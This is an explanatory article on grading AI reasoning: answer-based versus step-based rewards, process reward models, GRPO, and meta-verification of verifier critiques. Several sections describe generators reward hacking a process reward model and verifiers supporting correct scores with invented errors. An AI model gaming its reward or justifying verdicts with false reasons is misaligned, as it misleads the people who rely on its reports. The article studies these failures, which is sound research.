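# Meta-verification: grading a verifier's reasoning, and how it relates to grading answers and grading steps

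## What can be graded: the answer, the steps and the critique

Meta-verification is a technique for training and checking AI models that grade the work of other models. A generator model writes a solution to a problem or a proof of a theorem. A verifier model reads the problem and the solution and returns a verdict, either a score or a decision to accept or reject. Many verifiers also write a critique, an analysis that includes the errors they claim to have found. In meta-verification, a meta-verifier checks whether the errors named in the critique exist and whether they justify the verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave the technique its present form in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they trained a model to write mathematical proofs.

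Meta-verification extends an older argument about what a training reward should measure. Developers can reward a model for reaching the right answer or for getting each step right. When the grader is a model that explains its grades, its explanations can be graded too.

### Rewards and where they come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that the model's parameters determine. Because of the element of chance, the same prompt yields different solutions on different attempts. Reinforcement learning makes use of that variety: the training program samples solutions, attaches a number called the reward to each, and adjusts the parameters so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the aim as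 maximising an expected reward. With $p$ for the problem, $\tau$ for the sampled solution and $\theta$ for the parameters, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(p,\tau)].$$

Training pushes the model towards whatever $R$ measures, which may or may not be sound mathematics.

A reward needs a baseline, since a reward of 1 means little on a problem that every attempt solves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of $G$ sampled solutions, write $\bar r$ for the average reward and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards. A solution with reward $r_i$ then gets an "advantage"

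$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the first earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. The update makes solutions like the first more likely and solutions like the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal. An older method, PPO, trains a separate network to supply the baseline, often one as large as the model. GRPO does without this network, though it often needs far more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

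GRPO specifies how training uses a reward, but not where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name, replaced the usual learned grader with a fixed function that returns yes or no. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with a known one; for a program, it can run a set of tests. These checks can be wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error: rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones.

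RLVR requires an answer key. Yang and colleagues give creative writing and open-ended question answering as tasks where several different outputs may be good. Even where a key exists, checking only the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, a limitation that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Human experts could grade the steps of a handful of solutions, but a training run samples too many for them to read. Developers therefore train a model on a limited set of judgements and use it to score solutions that no person has seen.

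### One solution, several graders

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a model's solution to a school-level problem that separates the kinds of grader neatly. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He closes on Monday and Friday, sells 20 crates over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. By how many crates does he miss his target? He sold 65, so he missed it by 55. The model's solution, lightly condensed, went like this:

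1. Sam was closed on Monday, so the sum is 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18.
2. That makes 120 − 55 = 65 crates.
3. He needed to sell 120 crates but only sold 65, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55.

The final answer, 55, is right, but the reasoning contains two errors. Step 2 calculates total sales as 55 when they are 65. Step 3 then treats the result of subtracting that total from 120 as the number of crates sold, when it should be the number unsold, and subtracts it from 120 again. The second subtraction undoes the first, so step 3 always returns the total used in step 2. Here that wrong total happens to equal the correct number of unsold crates. If only the addition were corrected, the same reasoning would give 65, which is wrong.

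Answer matching compares 55 with 55 and pays the full reward.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned grader that reads the problem and the complete solution and returns one score:

$$r=R(p,\tau).$$

An ORM grades solutions without an answer key. The key is used earlier, to produce the training labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained an ORM to predict whether a solution is correct, and usually determined correctness by automatically checking the final answer. They acknowledge that this mislabels solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The crates solution would be labelled "correct", so an ORM that reproduced its labels faithfully would give it a score close to 1.

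A process reward model (PRM) returns a score for every step, given the problem and the steps before it:

$$r_i=R(p,\tau_{1:i-1},\tau_i).$$

To train their PRM, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mark count as correct, and the marked step and all later steps count as incorrect. In the crates solution, the first mistake is in step 2, so the labels are correct, incorrect and incorrect, and a good PRM might return scores of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores into a single number that represents the probability that every step is correct. In this example, the product is about 0.002.

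PRMs differ in what a step score means. Liu and colleagues explain that some training labels record whether a step is correct in itself, while others record how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer. Under a contribution label, step 3 of the crates solution could get full marks because it arrives at 55. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise PRMs in general for measuring only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. This criticism fits contribution labels well but seems too broad, because Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues had people judge the steps themselves.

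A step score also locates a mistake without explaining it, and labels that stop at the first mistake leave later ones unrecorded. Lightman and colleagues stopped there partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and partly to limit the cost of labelling. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read to the end. Their reason is that a model's proof often contains a minor slip before the fatal error, so they separate recoverable errors from fatal ones. The crates solution follows the same pattern, with an addition error followed by a confusion about what the number means.

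### Grading the critique

A generative verifier reads a problem and a solution, often with a grading rubric, and writes out its reasoning as a critique before giving a score. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes this approach in its subtitle as "Reward Modeling as Next-Token Prediction", meaning that the model generates the grade as text, like any other output. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes the advantage of such a grader as its ability to supply a rationale along with the reward. A generative verifier can serve as an ORM or a PRM, since it can judge a whole solution or go through it step by step.

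Shao and colleagues grade proofs on a three-value scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap. The crates solution gets 0 because step 3 relies on a misreading of the quantity in hand. Below are three critiques a verifier might write to accompany that score, and how a meta-verifier should judge each.

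| Critique, each with a verdict of 0 | Does the named error exist? | Does it justify the verdict? | Meta-verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 adds the sales to 55 instead of 65. Step 3 mistakes unsold crates for sold ones. The right answer is a coincidence. | Yes, both errors do | Yes | 1 |
| The solution leaves out Thursday's sales. | No: step 1 subtracts Thursday's 18 crates | No | 0 |
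| The solution mentions the Monday closure and omits the Friday one. | Yes | No: the omission changes nothing | 0 or 0.5, depending on the rubric |

All three verdicts are right, so checking only the score can't distinguish between the critiques. The critique about Thursday contains an invented error, a flaw that the verifier reports but that is not in the solution. Shao and colleagues call this a hallucinated issue. The critique also misses the two real errors, in steps 2 and 3. The critique about Friday shows why a meta-verifier has to check whether a flaw justifies the verdict, as well as whether it exists. The solution does omit Friday, but no sensible marker would fail Sam's arithmetic over that.

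A meta-verifier can grade a critique with or without an expert's annotation of the proof. The one that Shao and colleagues trained is reference-free when it grades, using only the problem, the proof, the critique and a rubric. The one in *AdvancedMathBench* is reference-based. It compares the critique with an expert's annotation of the same proof and scores their agreement on a four-level scale that covers the verdict, the quality of the reasons and the coverage of the errors. Coverage matters when a critique is true but incomplete. If a verifier reported the slip in addition but overlooked the error in step 3, a reference-free check would find nothing false in the critique, while comparing it with an expert's annotation would reveal the omission. The reference-based method requires someone to write that annotation first.

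### Why proofs defeat answer matching

Answer matching fails on the crates problem only because two errors happen to cancel, but on a proof it has nothing useful to check, because the problem already states the conclusion. For example, one attempt to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even writes the numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$, adds them to get $2(a+b+1)$, and concludes that the sum is even. Another notes that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, and reaches the same conclusion. The second attempt doesn't prove the claim, because it tests only two of infinitely many cases.

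Shao and colleagues criticize final-answer rewards on two grounds. When a problem has a final answer, the reward is an unreliable guide to the reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. In theorem proving, the reward often does not apply at all. For a related reason, Kong and colleagues dropped true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from their collection of problems, since a model can guess the answers.

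Proofs in a formal language are an exception, because a computer program can check every inference in them. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs a reader, and Pandit and colleagues set a strict standard for that reader. Each step must be correct and adequately supported, so a claim that X follows from Y gets no credit if the proof has not justified Y. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, even if the step would be fine on its own, so one bad step near the start can make nearly every later step count as wrong.

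### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Researchers who test a verifier on proofs usually have experts sort the proofs into valid and invalid ones, and then compare the verifier's decisions with theirs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Take a made-up test with 40 valid and 60 invalid proofs:

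| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Invalid proofs | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The TPR is 36/40, or 0.90, and the TNR is 24/60, or 0.40. This verifier is lenient: it rarely turns away good work and lets through more than half of the bad. Balanced F1 combines the two rates into their harmonic mean. Pandit and colleagues give the formula, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses the same measure:

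$$\text{Balanced F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot\text{TNR}}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}.$$

The balanced F1 here is 0.55, while the plain average of the two rates is 0.65. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a verifier that rejects few invalid proofs scores low even if it accepts nearly all valid ones. A verifier that accepted every proof would have a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0 and a balanced F1 of 0. Its ordinary F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of accepted proofs that are valid, would still be 0.57 on this test.

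Missed errors lower the TNR, since a verifier that overlooks the flaw in a bad proof tends to accept it. Invented errors lower the TPR when they lead the verifier to reject a good proof. An invented error in a bad proof affects neither rate, because the proof should be rejected anyway. Kong and colleagues therefore also report stricter figures, which count a verdict as correct only if the critique also agrees with the expert's annotation. Suppose 9 of the 24 correct rejections in the table are based on errors that do not exist. The ordinary TNR stays at 0.40, but counting only the 15 rejections with a sound reason lowers it to 0.25, and balanced F1 falls from 0.55 to 0.39.

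## Training experiments that compare rewarding answers with rewarding steps

### The first comparisons, in 2022 and 2023

Two early experiments shaped the debate over whether to reward answers or steps. The models were far weaker than today's, and neither experiment used the large-scale reinforcement learning that later became standard. Their results seemed to conflict, for reasons that still matter.

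Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. The crates solution would count toward trace error.

One version of the model learned from answers only. Given five worked examples in its prompt, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept those that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle for up to five rounds. Another version learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer. Final-answer error was almost the same, 23.5% for the model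 trained on answers and 22.3% for the model trained on human solutions. Trace error was 19.8% for the model trained on answers and 11.4% for the other.

The trace figures are noisy because annotators disagreed about what a wrong step is. The two rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one annotator is enough. The first rate is higher either way. Answers also required much less supervision, at one to four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a full solution.

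This comparison doesn't settle which reward is better, because imitating good solutions is not the same as earning a reward for good steps. To compare the rewards, Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM, using 9,856 step labels that people gave to 1,560 solutions to train the PRM. They then used each grader to choose among the 96 test solutions and to select material for further training. For the further training, the ORM picked the best whole solution, while the PRM picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step.

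| Training of the generator | Choice among 96 test solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompt examples, then solutions picked by an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
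| Human solutions, then solutions picked by an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then steps picked by a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The bottom two rows come closest to directly comparing the two graders as sources of reward, and their results are tied. The third row is more surprising. That model was trained without any human judgements of steps, yet its trace error was less than half that of the model trained directly on right answers. Although the ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, its predictions agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with the human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

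Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion with harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. They could see the correct final answer but no model solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer.

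The generator was a fixed model built on GPT-4, and these rewards never trained it. It wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, a reward model chose one, and an automatic check graded the final answer. The system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when the PRM chose. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

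Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that those results don't isolate the effect of step labels. They deliberately showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer solutions", meaning wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had made at least one mistake in judging each of them. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and contained randomly chosen solutions instead.

Lightman and colleagues then ran a cleaner test with smaller models. They trained three reward models on the same solutions, changing only the labels. The first model learned from step labels supplied by the large PRM instead of people, the second from the large PRM's verdict on each whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer. The model trained on step labels did best at every training set size. The one trained on whole-solution verdicts also beat the one trained on answer checks,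 which suggests that an answer-trained ORM has two separate problems. Its labels mark solutions as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer, and they don't show where a bad solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues think the second problem explains most of the PRM's strength, because nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error somewhere, so marking the whole solution incorrect provides little information.

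"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes its apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. In its small-scale runs, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of answer supervision, and the PRM did better only with more step labels. That seems plausible, but the two studies also used their graders differently. The PRM's clear win came from picking the best of many finished solutions, which is less demanding of a grader than training a generator against its scores.

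### Labelling steps without people

Eight hundred thousand human judgements are expensive, and few people can judge advanced mathematics at all. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaces them with sampling. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the procedure. A model takes a solution up to some step and finishes it several times. The step's score is the proportion of these continuations that succeed. With $N$ continuations, final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and known answer $a^*$, the score of step $i$ is

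$$\hat s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*].$$

The method needs an answer key, but nobody has to read the steps. It produces a contribution label, which depends on the model that continues the solution.

The crates problem shows how far such a label can stray from whether the step is correct. The known answer is 55. Step 2 of the model's solution wrongly adds the sales to 55 and gets 120 − 55 = 65. Suppose a model continues from there eight times, with these made-up results:

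- Five continuations mistake the 65 for crates sold, subtract it from 120 and answer 55.
- One notices the addition error, redoes the sum and answers 55.
- Two stop at 65 and give that as the answer.

Six of the eight continuations reach 55, so the wrong step scores 0.75. With the addition corrected, step 2 reads 120 − 65 = 55. A model just as prone to the same misreading might then mistake 55 for the number of crates sold in five of the eight continuations, subtract it from 120 and answer 65. The other three would stop at 55, so the correct step would score 0.375, half as much as the wrong one. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to score the wrong addition above the correct one.

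The score also varies by chance. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.75, its standard error is about 0.15. More continuations reduce the error, but the computation adds up quickly. Labelling all 15 steps of a solution with eight continuations each means generating 120 further partial solutions. Liu and colleagues explain that a later method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error. If continuations from the middle mostly succeed, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. A 15-step solution then needs only four checks, or 32 continuations. This saving depends on continuations failing once an error has occurred. In the crates example, the score after step 2 is 0.75, so the search would move on to later steps.

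*LeanPRM* (2026) classifies Math-Shepherd as a method that avoids human step labels but doesn't cover open-ended proofs. Math-Shepherd labels a step by sampling completions from it and checking whether they reach the known final answer, so it can't label steps in problems without an answer key, however many completions it samples.

### Why answer matching took over

By 2025, prominent large-scale training runs were using answer matching. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) name DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math as pioneering examples. Yang and colleagues point out that an answer check can grade huge numbers of sampled solutions without anyone inspecting them. The check also needs no training.

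A PRM requires much more work. Its developers have to decide what counts as one step, and there is no obvious rule because models write in such different styles. Some methods score single tokens, while others merge neighbouring steps. Developers also need labels for those steps, which brings the problems just described. During training, the PRM has to run on every sampled solution.

A better training signal might have justified the cost of PRMs, but it was not clear that they provided one. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often the better choice for selecting among solutions, but that answer-level rewards can beat them in reinforcement learning. They blame noisy step scores and severe reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. They suggest that the noise may come from having too few step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*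 (2026) argues that a learned step grader gives up two advantages of RLVR, whose checks against known answers are hard to game and easy to understand.

Replacing the answer check with a PRM reward can sharply lower accuracy, but it doesn't always. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and replaced the answer check with the product of a PRM's step scores. Accuracy was 31.2% on GSM8K, against 71.1% with answer matching, and 14.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, against 39.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same substitution lowered accuracy by less than one point on either test.

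Agrawal and colleagues also plot both rewards during training. The PRM reward climbs while the rate of right answers stays nearly flat, the pattern expected from reward hacking. But the curves come from prompts chosen for their difficulty, on which every method stayed close to zero, so the collapse on the ordinary tests is better evidence. In one response they print, the model lays out a geometry problem in neat numbered steps and gets a high PRM score, but its answer is wrong.

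Answer matching has a weakness of its own on hard problems, because a GRPO group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts get the same reward is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, this probability is about 0.66, and nearly all of it comes from groups in which every attempt is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues found that all of their 1.5-billion-parameter model's attempts failed on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before GRPO, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. Step scores could provide a signal on these problems, if training could use them without letting them override the answer check.

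### Step judgements with the answer check in charge

The main experiments of 2026 still base rewards primarily on the final answer and limit the role of judgements about the reasoning, though in quite different ways.

#### Requiring a sound derivation as well

Wang and colleagues pay a reward only if the final answer is right and a verifier also accepts the derivation:

$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{answer correct}]\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{derivation accepted}].$$

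The verifier gives one verdict on the whole derivation, so it is not a process reward model in the strict sense. It is meant to catch solutions that reach the correct answer through a flawed derivation, which answer matching accepts. Wang and colleagues had experts annotate model responses to 2,500 science and mathematics questions and found that 16.98% of the responses were of this kind.

Two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, were trained for 300 steps with PPO. The verifier in every run was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the baseline it checked only the final answer, and in the other runs it checked the derivation too. Checking the derivation raised the 8B model's average score on seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 37.12% to 41.70%, and the 14B model's from 43.15% to 47.07%. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students,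 the 14B model's score rose from 28.85% to 37.14%.

This is fairly good evidence that rejecting flawed derivations can improve answers, since both conditions use the same verifier model. The gain is less uniform than the paper claims. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the 14B model's score fell from 41.26% to 31.60%. The results table also gives only one figure for each condition and doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

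The verifier's ability also matters. When Qwen3-8B judged the derivations, the 8B generator averaged 37.16%, about the same as when the larger verifier checked only the answers. Grading derivations with a weak verifier may therefore be no better than grading answers with a strong one.

#### Comparing wrong solutions with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use a real PRM and call their method PROGRS. The danger they want to avoid is a fluent wrong solution whose step scores earn it a net reward. For each group of attempts, they average the PRM scores of the wrong solutions and subtract that average from each of them. Right solutions keep their raw scores. The adjusted score $\tilde S_i$ is then added, with a weight $\lambda$, to the usual GRPO advantage from the answer check:

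$$A_i=\hat A_i+\lambda\tilde S_i.$$

In the earlier group of four attempts, the one right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and the three wrong ones have −0.58 each. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report a case in which a wrong solution scored 0.736 while the wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643. The other two scores below are invented to match that average, and $\lambda$ is set to 1 for simplicity.

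| Wrong solution | PRM score | Advantage with the raw score | Advantage with the centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.736 | +0.16 | −0.48 |
| B | 0.650 | +0.07 | −0.57 |
| C | 0.543 | −0.03 | −0.68 |

With raw scores, training would make two of the three wrong solutions more likely. Centring the scores keeps the three in the same order but gives them all negative advantages. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the answer check contributes nothing and the update depends only on the centred scores, so training still favours the wrong solutions that scored higher.

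Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its variance. The mathematics doesn't support this in general. Write $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid p)$ for the probability that the generator produces solution $\tau$. The gradient of its logarithm averages to zero over all solutions, but centring concerns only the wrong ones, and for those

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[\tau\text{ wrong}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid p)\big]=\nabla_\theta\Pr(\text{wrong}).$$

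That is zero only if a small change in the parameters doesn't affect the chance of a wrong answer. Otherwise, subtracting a positive average removes a push towards wrong answers, which is a better reason for centring than the one the paper gives.

The generator in the main experiment had 1.5 billion parameters and the frozen PRM had 7 billion. PROGRS also lowers a solution's score when its step scores fluctuate within stretches of three steps. With eight attempts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that here used only answer rewards, reached 68.4% with eight attempts and 69.7% with sixteen. Without centring, PROGRS dropped to 67.8%, so the PRM's raw scores did not help. Without the penalty for fluctuating step scores, it reached 71.8%.

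With a 7-billion-parameter generator, PROGRS beat an answer-only baseline on MATH-500 by 81.5% to 77.3%, but lost to it on problems from the 2023 AMC, another American competition, by 57.0% to 66.0%. These results seem to conflict with the paper's statement that the method matches or exceeds the larger-budget baseline across datasets.

#### Using step scores only when everything fails

VeriGate restricts the PRM further, using it only when every attempt in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO.

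In that case, each step gets the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps in the same solution. With $S_i$ steps in solution $i$ and a score of $r_{i,k}$ for step $k$, step $j$ receives

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i}r_{i,k}.$$

The method computes advantages by subtracting the group's average from these sums and dividing by their standard deviation, much as GRPO does with whole-solution rewards. An early step can therefore earn credit for the good later steps it makes possible. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages, and they present this as protection against one kind of reward hacking.

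Despite this protection, the method can still favour longer solutions. Suppose one wrong solution has two steps and another has four, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. The sums are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short solution, and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the long one. After normalisation, the first step of the long solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and the first step of the short one about −0.2, although the PRM gave both steps the same score. A PRM that habitually adds a fixed amount to each step's score would also favour longer solutions. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers changes to the sums, not to the step scores that go into them.

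VeriGate still beat plain GRPO in the reported tests. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but these are averages of relative gains. The mean score over six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one test, AMC. The larger model's rise on AIME from 6.67% to 10.00% is a relative gain of 50%, but it amounts to one more problem solved out of 30. Dr. GRPO, a revised form of GRPO that rewards only answers, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

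Restricting when the PRM is used seems to matter more than exactly how it scores. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the product of step scores gave an average of 10.0% over the six tests when the PRM was always on, and 26.7% when Agrawal and colleagues switched it on only for groups with no right answer. More elaborate formulas added about one more percentage point.

#### A small result in the other direction

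Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found that step rewards alone could beat answer rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. Their step reward compared the model's intermediate calculations with those in the reference solution, without a learned grader, and rewarded the share that matched, with a penalty for excessive length. Step rewards gave 63.73% accuracy on the 1,319 test problems, against 53.75% for answer rewards. A mixture with 10% of the weight on steps gave 49.30%, worse than either reward alone.

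This is weak evidence. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of a ten-point gap is luck. The measures of reasoning quality rest on just 45 problems. The model trained only on step rewards had the lowest share of logically valid solutions, 0.22 compared with 0.40 for answer rewards, and its solutions differed most from the reference length. The abstract nevertheless states that step rewards led to more valid steps and more fitting lengths. Better answers came with worse reasoning in this experiment, which is, if anything, the reverse of what Uesato and colleagues saw. This may be because a model can match many expected calculations without connecting them into an argument.

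### Accuracy gains from unreliable graders

All of these experiments evaluate a reward mainly by the accuracy of the generator trained with it. That is a sensible test for someone who has a fixed number of training samples and wants more right answers, but it is less informative about the total compute and labeling a method needs. For example, PROGRS can match an answer-only method with half the attempts per problem, but that comparison excludes the compute used to run a PRM several times larger than the generator and the labels used to train the PRM.

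A generator's accuracy after training is a poor guide to how well the grader assessed its reasoning. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B improved both generators, yet it gave the right verdict on only 45.92% of the benchmark's lucky solutions, which reach the right answer through a flawed derivation. Its success rate on ordinary training samples could be higher or lower, because Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from solutions on which the same model gave inconsistent verdicts across eight attempts, discarding flaws it always caught or always missed.

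A grader can miss many flaws and still help. Suppose it accepts 95% of sound solutions and 54% of lucky ones. The average rewards are then 0.95 and 0.54, so training will favour sound reasoning. Across the five verifiers that Wang and colleagues tried in training, higher scores on their benchmark went with better generators, with an $R^2$ above 0.92 for both model sizes. But a verifier that is good at spotting flawed derivations is often good at checking answers too, and five verifiers are too few to separate the effects of the two abilities.

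PRM scores are even harder to assess, because a PRM gives a number without any reasoning to check. Agrawal and colleagues had a second PRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, score the outputs of models trained against the first. The model trained directly on the product of PRM scores got 0.51 from the first PRM and 0.03 from the second. The VeriGate model got 0.20 and 0.14. The drop from 0.51 to 0.03 is good evidence that the model had learned the first PRM's quirks. The scores are weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that VeriGate improved reasoning, because both models reached the right answer only 1.6% to 1.7% of the time, and the second PRM was trained on the kind of label that rated the bad addition above the good one.

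Uesato and colleagues had people read the solutions, which measures the generator's reasoning more directly but still doesn't test the verifier's. Under the reward that Wang and colleagues use, a verifier that rejects a solution that reached the right answer by luck has the same effect on the generator whether it cites an invented error or the real flaw.

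## Why a verifier trained only on its scores can invent errors

A verifier that explains its verdicts needs a reward of its own. The simplest choice is to compare its scores with those of human experts, and Shao and colleagues began that way. Experts scored a set of proofs 1, 0.5 or 0. In training, the verifier wrote a critique of each proof, then a score, and earned

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

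where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's. The format reward is 1 if the response contains a fixed opening phrase and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. Neither factor depends on whether the critique is true. With the format in order, the reward is as follows.

| | Verifier gives 0 | Verifier gives 0.5 | Verifier gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
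| Expert gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expert gives 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A verifier loses reward when it misses an error. If it overlooks a fatal error and gives the proof 1, it earns 0, and if it overlooks the minor slip in a proof worth 0.5 and gives it 1, it earns 0.5. It also loses reward when it invents an error in a sound proof, because the score it gives then usually falls below the expert's. But if a proof is worth 0, a verifier that invents a fatal error and gives 0 earns 1, the same as if it had found the real flaw. It also earns 1 if it invents a minor slip in a proof worth 0.5 and gives 0.5. Shao and colleagues themselves point out this gap in how flawed proofs are rewarded, which lets a verifier support the right score with a false reason.

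GRPO then reinforces the false reasons. Suppose the verifier writes four critiques of a proof whose correct score is 0. One identifies the real flaw and two invent errors, but all three give the proof 0. The fourth finds no errors and gives it 1. The first three critiques each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so training makes the invented errors more likely along with the real one. If all four critiques give 0, every advantage is 0 and training doesn't favor the accurate critique.

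The reward can even favour inventing an error over reporting none. Suppose the verifier finds no flaw in a proof, but 70% of proofs like it deserve a score of 0 and the rest deserve 1. Scoring the proof 1 earns an average reward of 0.3, while scoring it 0 earns 0.7. The prompt asks the verifier to explain any erroneous step, so it is expected to support a low score with an error, which in this case it would have to invent.

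### The verdict as the verifier's final answer

The choice between rewarding answers and rewarding steps also applies to training a verifier. The verdict corresponds to a final answer, the critique to the working, and the expert's score to the answer key. The critique that rejects the crates solution for leaving out Thursday's sales reaches a right result through wrong reasoning, just as the solution itself does.

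*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, makes the general point that a reward is right or wrong only relative to what its designer wanted. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, then paying for a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. By the same standard, so is paying for a right verdict with a false critique. The review writes $\rho^+$ for the share of bad outputs that earn the reward and $\rho^-$ for the share of good outputs that don't. If these mistakes are otherwise random, they scale the training signal by

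$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

In the group of four critiques, two of the three unsound ones earn the reward, so $\rho^+=2/3$, $\rho^-=0$ and $J=1/3$. The sound critique's reward is 0.25 above the group's mean, but it would be 0.75 above if only sound critiques earned the reward. Training can exploit the reward's mistakes because an invented error that leads to the right score on a flawed proof earns full reward every time. If the mistakes were random, the smaller margin would be tolerable.

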